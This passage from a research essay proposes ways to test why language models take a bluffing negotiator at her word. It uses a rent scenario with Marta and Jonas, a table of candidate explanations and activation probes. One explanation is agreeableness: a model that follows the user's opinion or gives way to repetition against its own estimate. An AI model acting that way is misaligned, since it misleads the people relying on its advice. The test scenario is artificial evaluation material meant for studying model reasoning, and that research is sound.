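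MixTalk also shows that a model with good judgement can get a poor result. GPT-4.1-mini's estimates were as accurate as GPT-5-mini's, at 0.83, and it was the least paranoid model. But it spent 1.03 on checks and finished with an average payoff of −0.20, while GPT-5-mini spent 0.28 and finished with 0.56. A researcher who looked only at payoffs might have concluded that GPT-4.1-mini was easy to fool.

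In one pairing, Mahmud and colleagues also made talk free and checking impossible. The speaker lied much more, and the listener became less accurate and more paranoid. Because the listener also faced more lies, this result doesn't show that it reasoned worse without checks. A matched pair avoids this problem by using the same statement in both versions.

*Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used inspection games to test whether models learn what drives a particular person, such as greed or fear of risk. Recent models predicted players' choices almost as accurately as people did, but did not improve over successive rounds. Unlike people, they also failed to apply what they had seen of a player's motives to a different game. A test of posturing would be stronger if it also checked whether models carry over what they learn about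 a person. For example, after a model has watched Marta bluff about the rent, she could tell it that she never lowers the deposit, to see whether it takes her earlier bluff into account.

### Which results would support which explanation

The three answers, together with the controls, can distinguish the main explanations for why a model takes Marta at her word.

| Explanation | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
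|---|---|---|
| Literal comprehension | The model can't say what Marta wants Jonas to believe, or misses the hedge | It explains her aim correctly and still expects her to refuse 850 |
| Truth default | Without a record it puts the chance of a refusal at about 85%, but it gives roughly the right answers once it sees one | It starts near 50% |
| Neglect of motives | Its estimate is the same whether the speaker earns a share of the rent or a fixed fee, until a sentence points out the difference | It allows for the difference without help |
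| Agreeableness | Its estimate follows Jonas's opinion, or it gives way when Marta repeats herself although its private estimate stays the same | Neither Jonas's opinion nor Marta's persistence has much effect |
| Failure to act | It estimates 83% and 17%, then recommends paying 900 both times | Its advice changes when its estimate does |

Truth default and neglect of motives are easy to confuse because both lead to estimates that are too high. A model with a truth default starts too high but should lower its estimate when given a reason for suspicion, such as a poor record or an obvious motive. A model that neglects motives might adjust correctly for the record and still ignore a motive such as a commission.

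A model may recommend paying 900 even when it estimates that Marta would accept 850, either because it is too agreeable or because it fails to act on its estimate. To tell which, the researcher can remove the pressure by having Marta make her statement only once and Jonas express no view, and can supply the correct probability in the prompt. If the model still recommends 900 to Jonas when there is an 83% chance that Marta would accept 850, it has failed to turn the probability into a decision, because there is no pressure for it to give in to.

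With open-weight models, researchers can also examine internal activity. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the activity recorded while models judged whether statements, some containing a "not", were true. The classifiers identified the true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use that information in their answers until post-training fixed the problem. Researchers could use the same method on Marta's bluffs. If a classifier can tell from the model's activity which version of Marta will give way, but the model's estimates are the same for both, then the model has picked up the clue, and the error arises somewhere between that point and the answer.
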